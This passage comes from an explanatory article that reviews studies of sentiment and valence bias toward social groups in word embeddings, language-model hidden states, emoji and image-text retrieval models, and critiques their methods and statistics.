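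Dividing by the total discards the overall level of negativity. Probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 produce the same shares and the same 0.069, though the classifier would classify all three terms as positive. Three terms with probabilities of 0.9 each would score zero.

The score also depends heavily on the classifier's confidence. RNSB is about 0.40 for three terms with log-odds of −4, 0 and 4, but about 0.013 if the log-odds are −0.4, 0 and 0.4, which have the same order and relative spacing. Training includes a penalty on large weights, and a weaker penalty or longer vectors generally make the classifier more confident. A fair comparison of embeddings would therefore require scaling their vectors to the same length and checking that the ranking holds for several penalty strengths.

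Sweeney and Najafian tested common words for nationalities and religions in three embeddings.

| Identity terms | GloVe | word2vec | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| National origin | 0.6225 | 0.1945 | 0.0102 |
| Religion | 0.3692 | 0.1026 | 0.0291 |

They describe ConceptNet's scores as an order of magnitude lower than the others. This holds for three of the four comparisons, but ConceptNet's religion score is only about 3.5 times lower than word2vec's. In GloVe, a few nationalities had high probabilities of being classified as negative while others had very low ones, and *Indian*, *Mexican* and *Russian* showed similar patterns.

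GloVe scores about three times as high as word2vec here, whereas in Speer's test of first names word2vec was slightly worse than GloVe. The two tests use different words and different statistics, so neither gives a general ranking of the embeddings. ConceptNet scores lowest in both.

Sweeney and Najafian treat the lexicon as unbiased and so attribute any unevenness to the vectors. That assumption is reasonable for the lexicon's labels, but positive and negative words also differ in frequency, so a rarely mentioned nationality might get a high probability of negative sentiment merely because it is rare.

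### Complete systems in a 2018 competition

RNSB applies a simple classifier to single words. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) looks for the same kind of error in complete systems that score sentences. It introduces the Equity Evaluation Corpus, 8,640 short sentences built from eleven templates, such as *The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking*. The sentences can be paired with others that differ only in the person mentioned, for example by changing *my mom* to *my dad* or one first name to another.

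They added these sentences to the test data of a competition on emotion in tweets, without telling the competitors what the sentences were for. Fifty teams submitted 219 sets of predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, for five tasks. The table shows how many submissions had a statistically significant difference in each direction.

| Task | Women higher | Men higher | No clear gender difference | African American names higher | European American names higher | No clear race difference |
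|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Valence scores were higher for women and for European American names, which matches the direction of most of Rozado's leans. The differences were small, though, averaging 0.03 or less among the submissions with a significant difference. The largest difference for a single pair of sentences was 0.34.

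A submission without a significant difference was not necessarily fairer. On anger, the submissions with no clear gender difference changed their predictions by about 0.04 in one direction or the other when the gender changed, compared with less than 0.02 for most of the others. These larger changes cancelled out on average, and most of these systems also predicted the emotion of real tweets poorly. The race results all use the same forty names, so a significant difference shows that a system treats these names differently, but other names might give another result.

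Kiritchenko and Mohammad left the causes for later work, but their baseline system helps narrow them down. It used only words from the competition's training tweets, without word vectors or lexicons. Its predictions for African American and European American names differed by less than 0.002, and its valence scores were slightly higher for African American names. The training tweets therefore can't readily explain why 29 submissions favoured European American names. Ready-made vectors, language models and lexicons, which many teams used, are more likely sources. For gender, the baseline gave women higher valence, as most submissions did, so the tweets may have contributed to that difference.

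### Bias in the scoring tools

Researchers also use sentiment classifiers to measure bias in language models. They have a model write about different groups, then score the text with a classifier and compare the average scores. If the classifier scores otherwise identical sentences differently depending on the group they mention, the averages will differ even when the language model has no bias.

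In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of scoring tool on the Equity Evaluation Corpus. The corpus pairs every group with the same emotion words, so they attribute any gap in scores between groups to the tool.

| Tool | Women and men | European American and African American names |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Women higher by about 0.04 ($d=0.18$) | European American names higher by about 0.03 ($d=0.14$) |
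| Regard (how favourably a sentence presents a person) | Women higher by about 0.02 ($d=0.09$) | European American names higher by about 0.02 ($d=0.08$) |
| Toxicity (Perspective) | No reliable gap | No reliable gap |

The fourth tool, which measures how strongly a text leans toward one gender, had the largest gaps. The sentiment gaps are small and have the same directions as in the 2018 competition. Still, a study that finds a difference of 0.03 between two groups with a sentiment tool may have measured only the tool's bias. Scoring a set of matched sentences first provides a baseline. The toxicity result is better than the 2017 reports about *DeShawn* would suggest, although the corpus contains only forty names.

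Speer had suggested the simpler alternative of counting only the words on a sentiment list and inferring nothing about others. Names then get no sentiment score, but Zhang and colleagues found a related problem with VADER, a tool built on such a list. In pairs of sentences that differed in a person's wealth, the version with the stereotype scored 0.43 lower on average. They attribute this to *poor*, which the list counts as negative even when it only describes someone's income.

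### Skin-toned emoji

In *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (April 2026), Li, Meka and colleagues applied RNSB to emoji of people in various roles. Each emoji has a default version, usually yellow, and five skin-tone versions, and all six should have the same sentiment. The researchers tested one static model, emoji2vec, and four small language models. For the language models, they entered each emoji alone and took the vector at its last token.

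The table gives each version's average share of the negative probability in the language models. An equal share would be 0.167.

| Model | Default | Light | Medium-light | Medium | Medium-dark | Dark | Average RNSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.163 | 0.164 | 0.163 | 0.164 | 0.170 | 0.175 | 0.0057 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.177 | 0.157 | 0.180 | 0.204 | 0.0308 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.219 | 0.126 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.236 | 0.0821 |
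| Qwen 2 (1.5B) | 0.357 | 0.071 | 0.061 | 0.116 | 0.099 | 0.296 | 0.5310 |

Dark skin has the largest share in three of the four models. In Qwen the default version has an even larger one, so the pattern there isn't simply a matter of darker skin. For emoji2vec, the average RNSB is only 0.0004, but the model has just seven of the 82 roles. (Its published shares add up to about 1.25, evidently because of an error in the default figure.)

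The average shares also hide differences between roles. Qwen's average shares diverge from equality by about 0.23, while computing RNSB for each role and then averaging gives 0.53. If the published figures are in nats, more than half of the unevenness comes from patterns that vary by role, such as a tone that scores badly in the firefighter role but well in the teacher role. The same is true of the other three language models.

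Li and colleagues also ran a WEAT on each role, with five good and five bad emoji in place of pleasant and unpleasant words. Each test compares one emoji with one other, so the effect size $d$ is always 2 or −2. The average effect sizes, which are as high as 2, therefore show only how many roles had a positive or negative result, not how large the difference was in any role. They imply that the light-skinned emoji was closer to the good set than the dark-skinned one in 75 of 82 roles in Qwen, 74 in Gemma, 66 in Llama and 11 in Mistral.

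The two measures conflict for Mistral. Dark skin has the largest share of negative probability, but the dark-skinned emoji is closer to the good set in 71 roles. The sentiment list has only ten emoji, which may explain the conflict. Mistral also splits the dark skin tone into five tokens and every other tone into two, which could affect the vectors for reasons unrelated to sentiment. A better test would place the emoji in ordinary sentences and use sentiment directions estimated for each model.

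### Removing the lean

The simplest way to remove an identity term's positive or negative lean is to project a valence direction $d$ out of its vector, which leaves the term at exactly zero along $d$. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan used the same approach to remove grammatical gender. The bias-reduction step in Numberbatch builds on a related method for gender that Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016.

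A classifier can use directions other than $d$. Suppose a researcher estimates $d$ from a few pairs such as *good* and *bad*, and the positive and negative words in the lexicon differ by 0.4 along $d$ and by 0.2 along a perpendicular direction, $e$. If the words are equally spread in both directions, the classifier gives $d$ twice the weight of $e$. If one nationality lies 0.3 below another in both directions, the gap in their scores is proportional to 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.3, or 0.9. Removing $d$ by projection reduces this to 0.3. A test along $d$ would then find no remaining bias, but the classifier would retain a third of the gap.

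Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found this kind of problem in real embeddings in 2019. After two methods of removing gender bias, words that had leaned toward the same gender still clustered together, and a new classifier could largely recover each word's original leaning. *Nurse* may no longer be closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist* and *hairdresser*. The bias remains because a word's relations to thousands of other words don't all lie along one direction. Their experiments concerned gender associations, but the same reason applies to sentiment.

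Adversarial training doesn't require choosing a direction in advance. One model changes the vectors, while a second, the adversary, is trained to predict the unwanted information from them. The first model is trained to make the adversary fail while preserving whatever else the vectors are needed for. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Lemoine, Zhang and Mitchell, 2018) proposed the approach for biases such as those that appear when word vectors are used to complete analogies. *Reducing sentiment polarity for demographic attributes in word embeddings using adversarial learning* (Sweeney and Najafian, 2020) applied it to sentiment, with the aim of moving each identity term to a neutral point between the positive and negative words without distorting its meaning.

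Demographic information can remain in a representation even after an adversary fails to detect it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), the adversary predicted an author's demographic group no better than chance by the end of training, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same representations did substantially better. That experiment used representations of whole texts, but it suggests that training several new classifiers after the removal and scoring the identity terms with each would be a sensible check for word vectors too.

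Sweeney and Najafian also tested their debiased vectors in a neural network that detects toxic comments. Nakeshimana's lecture on this work, *Identifying and Mitigating Unintended Demographic Bias in Machine Learning for NLP*, describes how they inserted different identity terms into the same template sentences. For each term they computed the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one. With ordinary vectors, the AUC differed considerably between groups. The debiased vectors gave better results, though the lecture doesn't quantify the improvement.

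An AUC computed separately for each term can miss the error that a term's association with positive or negative sentiment would cause. If a network adds 0.3 to the toxicity score of every sentence containing *Mexican*, the order of those sentences stays the same, and so does the AUC. But more harmless sentences about Mexicans will cross the threshold for removal. The share of harmless sentences that the network flags for each term would reveal this increase.

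## Sentiment directions inside large language models

Researchers can train a sentiment classifier on the vectors inside large language models, as they can with word embeddings. The classifier's weights define a valence direction, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant. In these models, the vector for *person* depends on the words before it. If replacing *heterosexual* with *homosexual* in a sentence moves that vector toward the unpleasant end, the model associates *homosexual* with less pleasant words.

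### Why cosine tests break down

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer gives every token a new vector, called its hidden state. In the upper layers, where these vectors depend most on context, they are anisotropic, meaning that most of them point in similar directions. Two unrelated words can therefore have a cosine similarity close to 1.

A shared direction has little effect on the WEAT by itself, because the test subtracts one average cosine from another and most of what all the words have in common cancels out. A few coordinates with very large values cause a greater problem, since those values are often unrelated to meaning.

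Suppose one such coordinate varies between words with a standard deviation of 3, while another is 0.5 for pleasant words and −0.5 for unpleasant ones. Two sets of 25 words will typically differ by about 3 × √(2/25), or 0.85, in their averages on the meaningless coordinate. A score based on the difference between the two average vectors then varies by about 2.5 from word to word because of that coordinate, and by only 0.5 either way because of valence. (The numbers are invented.)

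### Learning a valence direction

Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, replaced cosines with a learned direction.

1. Enter each of the fifty pleasant and unpleasant words from the 2017 tests on its own and take its vector.
2. Train a support vector classifier, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two sets.
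3. Use the classifier's weights as the valence direction $v$.
4. Enter a description that ends in *person*, take that word's vector $E$ from the top layer, and compute its position $u=E\cdot v$. Higher values are more pleasant.

*Person* comes last because some models compute a word's vector using only the preceding words. In the invented example, the classifier would give little weight to the meaningless coordinate because it doesn't help separate the two sets.

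In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a classifier can almost always separate fifty points perfectly, even if their labels are random, so separating the fifty words proves little. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore compared the scores with the 1986 human ratings of 399 words. The table gives the correlations in the top layer of five models. The largest, GPT-Neo, has 1.3 billion parameters.

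| Model | Cosine method | Learned direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| T5 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| XLNet | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| ALBERT | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The learned direction is better in every model, but in RoBERTa it accounts for only 23% of the variance in the ratings, so RoBERTa's results for social groups deserve less weight.

### Twelve pairs of adjectives

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues chose twelve pairs of words and built all $2^{12}$ (4,096) descriptions that contain one word from each pair, in a fixed order that starts with age and ends with sex. For each pair, they divided the difference in average valence between descriptions with the first word and those with the second by the standard deviation over all the descriptions. A positive number in the table means that *person* is more pleasant, on average, in descriptions with the first word.

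| Pair | ALBERT | GPT-Neo | RoBERTa | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, old | −0.68 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.67 |
| Thin, fat | −0.02 | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Tall, short | 0.22 | −0.06 | 0.20 | −0.27 | 0.86 |
| Smart, stupid | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.48 |
| Educated, ignorant | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.81 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| Literate, illiterate | −0.18 | 0.17 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
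| Affluent, destitute | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.52 |
| White, black | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.08 |
| Heterosexual, homosexual | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Christian, Muslim | 0.27 | −0.15 | −0.63 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| Cisgender, transgender | 1.34 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Male, female | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.93 | 0.01 |

Only the pairs for sexual orientation and gender identity have a significant effect in the same direction in all five models. With 4,096 descriptions, even an effect of 0.06 is significant at the 5% level.

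Three of the five models represent men as slightly more pleasant than women. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues find this noteworthy because psychologists have found the opposite in people, and they suggest that the training text may portray women negatively. But the largest effect by far is in T5, which represents women as more pleasant, so the five models don't support a general conclusion about gender.

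The effect sizes also depend on one another. Every word appears in exactly half of the descriptions, combined equally often with all the others, so $d^2/4$ is the share of the variance in valence that a pair explains by itself. For the twelve pairs together,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{d_i^2}{4}\le 1$$

If all twelve pairs had equal effects and nothing else mattered, each $d$ would be about 0.58. A pair's effect size therefore falls if another pair's contrast is stronger, even if the first pair's effect on the vectors stays the same.

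By this calculation, the separate effects of the twelve pairs explain 82% to 87% of the variance in ALBERT, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, but only 48% in XLNet and 39% in T5. The rest comes from particular combinations of words. In XLNet and T5, adding the separate effects of *black* and *female*, for example, may therefore poorly estimate their combined effect.

GPT-Neo has six effects of at least 0.5, more than any other model, and Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues (2023) take this as evidence that larger models are more biased. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) had found that larger models seemed to encode less bias, but warned that finding no significant associations doesn't show that a model is unbiased. The five models in the 2023 study differ in design and training text as well as size, so comparing them can't establish whether larger models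 are more biased.

### How the words affect the result

GPT-Neo's two largest effects are for *affluent* and *destitute* and for *educated* and *ignorant*. Some of the effect may come from the topics of the seed words that define the model's valence direction, which include *poverty* on the unpleasant side and *diploma* on the pleasant side. *Ignorant* is also an insult. The researchers chose it because *uneducated* is about ten times rarer than *educated*. *Ignorant* is closer to *educated* in frequency but is a less exact opposite.

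The descriptions are also unnatural, since people rarely mention more than one or two such characteristics at a time. The words closest to *person* may have the most influence, but testing every order of twelve words would have required about two trillion descriptions.

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues used GPT-Neo to test every order of a shorter description with five pairs. From the resulting 3,840 descriptions, they took the most pleasant tenth and the most unpleasant tenth. If a word had no effect, it would appear in about half of the descriptions in each group.

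| Word | Share of the most pleasant tenth | Share of the most unpleasant tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual | 94% | 0.3% |
| Cisgender | 70% | 7% |
| Christian | 65% | 49% |
| Black | 64% | 45% |
| Female | 53% | 48% |

The opposite word of each pair accounts for the rest, so *homosexual* appears in nearly all of the most unpleasant descriptions. This agrees with the longer test, although Rozado's results suggest that *gay* might have scored better than the more clinical *homosexual*. *Christian* now looks more pleasant than *Muslim*, the reverse of GPT-Neo's result with twelve pairs. The difference between *male* and *female* also reverses, though it is small in both tests. These reversals appeared when only the descriptions changed, so a modest effect from a single template is weak evidence about a model's general associations.

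### Asking a model to reconsider

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* to test whether asking a model to avoid bias changes its hidden states. They tested four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model first judged whether a twelve-word description fit common expectations, contradicted them or couldn't be evaluated. The researchers then repeated the description in a second message and told the model to make sure its understanding was unbiased.

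They learned the valence direction from the same fifty seed words. For words that the model splits into several tokens, they used the last token's vector. This gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 with the 1986 ratings, compared with 0.37 to 0.71 for the first token, which the model processes before the rest of the word.

Their measure of the overall spread, Global-VF (for valence fluctuation), is the average squared distance of the valence positions from their mean. For $N$ descriptions with positions $u_1,\dots,u_N$ and mean $\bar u$,

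$$\text{Global-VF}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i-\bar u)^2$$

Local-VF measures one pair of words. Let $X$ be the descriptions with one word of the pair, such as *white*, and $Y$ the matching descriptions with *black*:

$$\text{Local-VF}=\frac{\bar u_X-\bar u_Y}{\operatorname{std}(u)}$$

The table shows the effect size from the 2023 study as the fall in Global-VF after the second message, averaged over three wordings. Global-VF is a variance, so the last column uses that average to calculate the fall in the standard deviation, which is smaller.

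| Model | Correlation with human ratings | Fall in Global-VF | Range over the three wordings | Fall in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.86 | 77% | 71–89% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.87 | 88% | 82–91% | 65% |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.84 | 73% | 55–85% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.75 | 86% | 70–96% | 62% |

The average fall was 89% and 84% for the two wordings with extra guidance, and 69% for the one without. Some of the fall may come simply from repeating the description in a longer conversation. A useful control would be a second message that repeats the description without asking the model to reflect.

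The fall begins in the middle-to-deep layers. To find out whether any one layer causes it, Zhang and colleagues set the weights of layers near that point to zero, one layer at a time. The final result hardly changed, which suggests that the fall doesn't depend on a single layer.

The results for individual pairs are much less uniform. Local-VF moved closer to zero in only 53% of cases in Llama 3.1 and 70% in Qwen, and in each of the four models it moved further from zero for some pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe these moves away from zero as amplified bias, but Local-VF can rise while the gap between groups shrinks, because it divides the gap by the standard deviation. Suppose two groups differ by 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.60, so Local-VF is 0.50. If the gap falls to 0.20 and the standard deviation to 0.30, Local-VF rises to 0.67. Given the average falls in standard deviation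 shown in the table, Local-VF would have to roughly double in Mistral and nearly triple in Llama 3.1 before the gap grew.

The models' answers are better evidence that reflection doesn't help all groups equally. When Llama 3 had first judged a description contrary to expectations, it switched to "cannot be evaluated" in 86.5% of cases with *heterosexual* but only 48.1% with *homosexual*. It moved toward the neutral answer for both *tall* and *short*, for which its initial answers had differed more.

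A more neutral answer isn't always better. Llama 3.1 refused to answer questions about intelligence after one wording of the second message but answered them after another. Zhang and colleagues also note that they tested only multiple-choice judgments, so the results may not apply to longer, freely written text.

### Comparing a model with a reference

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new text, can change its associations. It also changes the geometry of the hidden states, so valence scores from before and after fine-tuning aren't directly comparable. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* by describing each sentence through its similarity to a fixed set of other sentences.

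1. Choose 1,000 neutral anchor sentences $a_1,\dots,a_m$.
2. For any sentence $x$, average the final layer's vectors over its tokens to get $e(x)$.
3. Replace that vector with its cosines to the anchors, $r(x)=[\cos(e(x),e(a_1)),\dots,\cos(e(x),e(a_m))]$.
4. For sentences about a group, measure the average distance to negative sentences, such as one calling a person unreliable, minus the average distance to positive ones:

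$$B=\operatorname*{mean}_{s,n}\lVert r(s)-r(n)\rVert-\operatorname*{mean}_{s,p}\lVert r(s)-r(p)\rVert$$

5. Subtract the original model's value from the fine-tuned model's value: $\Delta B=B_{\text{fine-tuned}}-B_{\text{original}}$.

Here $s$ runs over the group's sentences, $n$ over the negative sentences and $p$ over the positive sentences. A negative $\Delta B$ means the group has moved toward the negative sentences.

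To test the method, Jeliński and colleagues fine-tuned one version of each of three models on harmless data and another on deliberately harmful data, then blended the two versions in five proportions. They compared $\Delta B$ with changes in three measures of the models' output. In the table, LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute and makes only a restricted change to the weights. The AUC is the probability that $\Delta B$ is lower in a random case where output bias clearly rose than in a random case where it did not.

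| Output measure | Model | Full fine-tuning: correlation | AUC | LoRA: correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (WildGuardMix) | Mistral | −0.67 | 0.93 | −0.61 | 0.78 |
| | Llama | −0.68 | 0.89 | −0.65 | 0.92 |
| | Gemma | −0.37 | 0.78 | −0.04 | 0.77 |
| Agreement with stereotypes (DecodingTrust) | Mistral | −0.82 | 0.75 | −0.77 | 0.99 |
| | Llama | −0.84 | 0.91 | −0.75 | 0.92 |
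| | Gemma | −0.34 | 0.76 | −0.14 | 0.65 |
| Toxic text (ToxiGen) | Mistral | −0.19 | 0.78 | −0.43 | 0.86 |
| | Llama | −0.62 | 0.91 | −0.50 | 0.74 |
| | Gemma | −0.31 | 0.69 | −0.25 | 0.69 |

The correlation is significant in 15 of the 18 settings. Gemma has the weakest results, perhaps because it has about 4 billion parameters, roughly half as many as the others. The calculation takes about three minutes per model, compared with 9 to 156 minutes for the output tests.

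Valence explains only part of this success. On Llama, the method reached an AUC of 0.96 for harmful answers, compared with 0.78 for a sentence version of the WEAT and 0.86 for a measure of how far the vectors had moved, regardless of valence. The correlations also pool different groups and versions of a model. They could be strong mainly because harmful training makes a model worse toward everyone, so they don't show that $\Delta B$ can identify which group a model treats worst. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) makes a related comparison between valence associations and search results for models that match images with text.

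### Embeddings from commercial companies

These studies of hidden states all used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for the much larger commercial models that most people use. Companies rarely release the hidden states of those models, but several sell separate embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search and similar tasks. *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models* (Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo, 2025) ran the SC-WEAT on five embedding models, using the eight female and eight male words from the 2022 study of GloVe and fastText. The table shows the share of frequent words that lie closer to the female words.

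| Model | Top 1,000 words | Top 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64% | 63% |
| Cohere | 29% | 33% |
| Google | 28% | 29% |
| BGE | 21% | 46% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 14% |

Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues found that frequent words lean male in GloVe and fastText, but OpenAI's model is an exception. Anisotropy makes the percentage of male-leaning words hard to interpret, however. If all the vectors share a direction that lies slightly closer to the male words, nearly every word's score shifts toward the male side. This shift would not affect the correlation between the scores and a sentiment lexicon, because calculating a correlation subtracts the average score.

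The same problem may affect the results for race. Between 81% and 96% of the 100,000 words are closer to the list of words for white people than to the list for Black people. ChatGPT generated both lists, and they aren't well matched. The white list includes *American*, *British* and *German*, which appear in text on almost any subject, while the Black list includes *Congolese* and *Haitian*.

Chuthamsatid and colleagues sorted the most strongly gendered words into clusters without using a sentiment lexicon, and GPT-3.5 labelled the clusters. In OpenAI's model, the clusters of positive and negative sentiment words are both on the male side, while the female side has clusters for food, fashion, healthcare and shopping. These clusters can't show whether the male or female words are more pleasant overall, but correlating the existing gender scores with the NRC VAD ratings would show this.

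### Word associations in people and models

*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) uses word associations instead of vectors. The associations came from people and from three language models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku. People and models had given three responses to each of about 12,000 cue words, 100 times per word, for roughly 3 million responses from each source.

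1. Link each cue word to its responses, with a stronger link for a more frequent response.
2. Activate a word for a group, such as *Muslim*. At each step, an active word keeps half its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links.
3. After a fixed number of steps, record the activation of every word and adjust for how central words are in the network.
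4. Use a regression to test whether the more active words have higher valence in the VAD lexicon.

In an invented example, *Muslim* starts with 100 units of activation and has links of strength 30 to *religion* and 20 to *mosque*. It passes 30 and 20 units along those links and keeps the other 50. A positive regression coefficient means that activation tends to reach pleasant words.

In the human network, *Christian* and *Buddhist* had relatively positive associations, while *Muslim* and *atheist* had negative ones. All three models had more positive associations for *Muslim* than people did, and less positive ones for *Buddhist*. *African* had negative associations in people and in all the models. All three models showed differences between sexual orientation groups, while people showed almost none. In Llama 3, *gay* and *lesbian* were more positive and *bisexual* more negative.

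Abramski and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected some biases during fine-tuning. This can't be the only explanation for the result on religion, because *Muslim* also scored as more pleasant than *Christian* in the twelve-pair test of GPT-Neo, RoBERTa and XLNet, which had no chatbot training of this kind.

The models also differ from people on politics. As measured with a lexicon of emotion words, anger, disgust, fear and sadness were more closely associated with Republicans in people and in Mistral, but with Democrats in Llama 3. In Haiku, only fear differed significantly between the parties among these four emotions, and it was closer to Republicans. These language models don't all lean the same way, unlike the static embeddings in Rozado's study.

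The human data make this comparison more informative than a test of models alone, but the networks differ in size. Haiku's has 64,599 links and the human one has 317,344, so activation can spread along far fewer routes in Haiku's. Some group words are also ambiguous, such as *straight*, which describes lines as well as people.

### What valence leaves out

Two groups can have equally positive associations for different reasons. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) distinguishes a stereotype's direction, or how favourable it is on a given topic, from its representativeness, or how much of it concerns that topic.

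Researchers asked ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, for 50 characteristics that Americans would associate with each of 87 social categories, and used dictionaries to find the words about warmth and competence. Suppose 10 of the 50 words for one group concern competence, 8 of them favourable and 2 unfavourable. Competence then has a representativeness of 10/50, or 0.2, and a direction of (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Another group with 24 favourable and 6 unfavourable competence words has the same direction but a representativeness of 0.6, so competence is three times as prominent in its stereotype.

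ChatGPT described the competence of engineers and musicians almost equally favourably, but competence made up more of the description of engineers. Warmth was likewise equally favourable for Christians and Hindus but more prominent for Christians. Across the categories, direction (how favourable the words were) explained only 5% to 6% of the variance in representativeness (how prominent the category was). A sentiment score can therefore show no difference between two groups even if a model regularly describes one in terms of ability and the other in terms of something else.

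The results for men and women are less clear. Nicolas and Caliskan report that warmth is more representative of women (effect size 1.40), but that its direction doesn't differ significantly between men and women. However, the effect size for direction is 1.00 (p = 0.056), so the data are also compatible with a substantial difference in direction.

Both properties help predict overall valence, measured by asking ChatGPT to rate how positively American society views each category. The direction of warmth and competence explained 14% of the variance in these ratings. Adding representativeness raised this to 20%, and allowing direction to count more when a topic is more prominent raised it to 32%. Other topics, such as health or political beliefs, may account for some of the remaining variance.

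ChatGPT gave only warnings when the prompt concerned Black people, so the ChatGPT analysis excludes that category. Its words about competence were similarly favourable for Hispanic and white surnames, but they made up 43% of the words for white surnames and 31% for Hispanic ones.

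## Whether measured associations predict decisions about people

Skewed associations in an embedding can harm people when a system acts on them. The strongest evidence for this comes from models that match images with text. These models represent images and sentences as vectors in one shared space, where a photograph of a dog lies close to the sentence *a photo of a dog*. To search a collection, a program computes the cosine between the query and every item and returns the closest items. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* covers three of these models: Salesforce's BLIP-2 and two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP.

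### Faces and the sentences they retrieve

The main experiment used 6,000 pictures of faces, 1,000 for each combination of race (Asian, Black or white) and gender. To get enough pictures, the researchers blended photographs of people from the same group.

1. Put each of the 20,000 words of the NRC VAD lexicon into a neutral sentence, such as *This is the word happy*.
2. Give every face an SC-WEAT score against the sentences with the 25 most pleasant and the 25 most unpleasant words.
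3. Use the face as a query, retrieve the 500 closest sentences and average the human valence ratings of their words.
4. Within each group, compute the Spearman correlation between the scores from step 2 and the averages from step 3.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, using phrases such as *Black woman* to retrieve pictures from a set of 900 with valence ratings. Other versions measured group membership instead of valence. The table gives the average correlations.

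| Items scored | Association measured | Images retrieving text | Text retrieving images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures or words | Valence (baseline) | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Faces or group phrases | Valence | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary pictures or words | Social group | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Faces or group phrases | Social group (baseline) | 0.94 | 0.76 |

The average correlation over all 114 analyses is 0.83, but 42 of them are baselines and only 36 concern the valence of social groups. Those 36 average about 0.80, close to the valence baseline's 0.86. This is a strong result because the baseline uses only the 50 most pleasant and unpleasant items, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

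Black women had the least pleasant associations (−1.43), followed by Black men (−1.31). White men and women both scored about 0.45, and Asian women scored highest, at 1.21. Each figure is the group's distance, in standard deviations, from the average of the six groups, so the figures show the order of the groups but not the size of the differences.

The correlations compare faces within a group. Among Black women, for example, the faces with lower scores retrieved less pleasant words. The correlations would be just as high if all six groups had the same average, so they don't measure inequality between groups. Comparing the average valence of the words retrieved for each group would measure that inequality directly.

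The link also varies between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved pictures from text, the valence correlation was 0.86 for white women but only 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men. The researchers suggest that these men appear too rarely in the training data. They also conclude that larger models pass on more bias, since the correlation for white women's faces was 0.78 in the smaller CLIP model and 0.88 in the larger one. This is weak evidence for a general trend because it compares only two sizes of one model.

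### Why retrieval is a favourable case

Retrieval ranks items by cosine similarity, which is also what the SC-WEAT measures. The two results are therefore closely related by construction. Let $r$ be the correlation, across all 20,000 sentences, between a word's valence rating and its sentence's cosine with a given face. This is the lean of the face, with the face's vector serving as the axis. If the ratings and cosines roughly follow bell curves, the average valence of the 500 retrieved words is

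$$\bar V\approx\mu+2.34\,r\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the ratings. The 2.34 is how far the top 2.5% of a bell curve lies above its mean, on average, in standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a face with a lean of 0.10 would retrieve words about 0.05 more pleasant than average.

Under this approximation, the outcome is the lean multiplied by a constant. The high correlation therefore largely reflects the fact that fifty extreme words give nearly the same result as the whole lexicon. The finding is still useful in practice, because many search programs rank directly by cosine. But the experiment included no further training and no other information about the person, either of which could have weakened the association.

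The number of items retrieved matters too. Retrieving 500 of the 900 pictures, more than half the collection, lowers the 2.34 in the formula to about 0.71. People searching for pictures usually look at the first few, so averages over 500 results may not describe what they see.

### Changing the bias of an embedding on purpose

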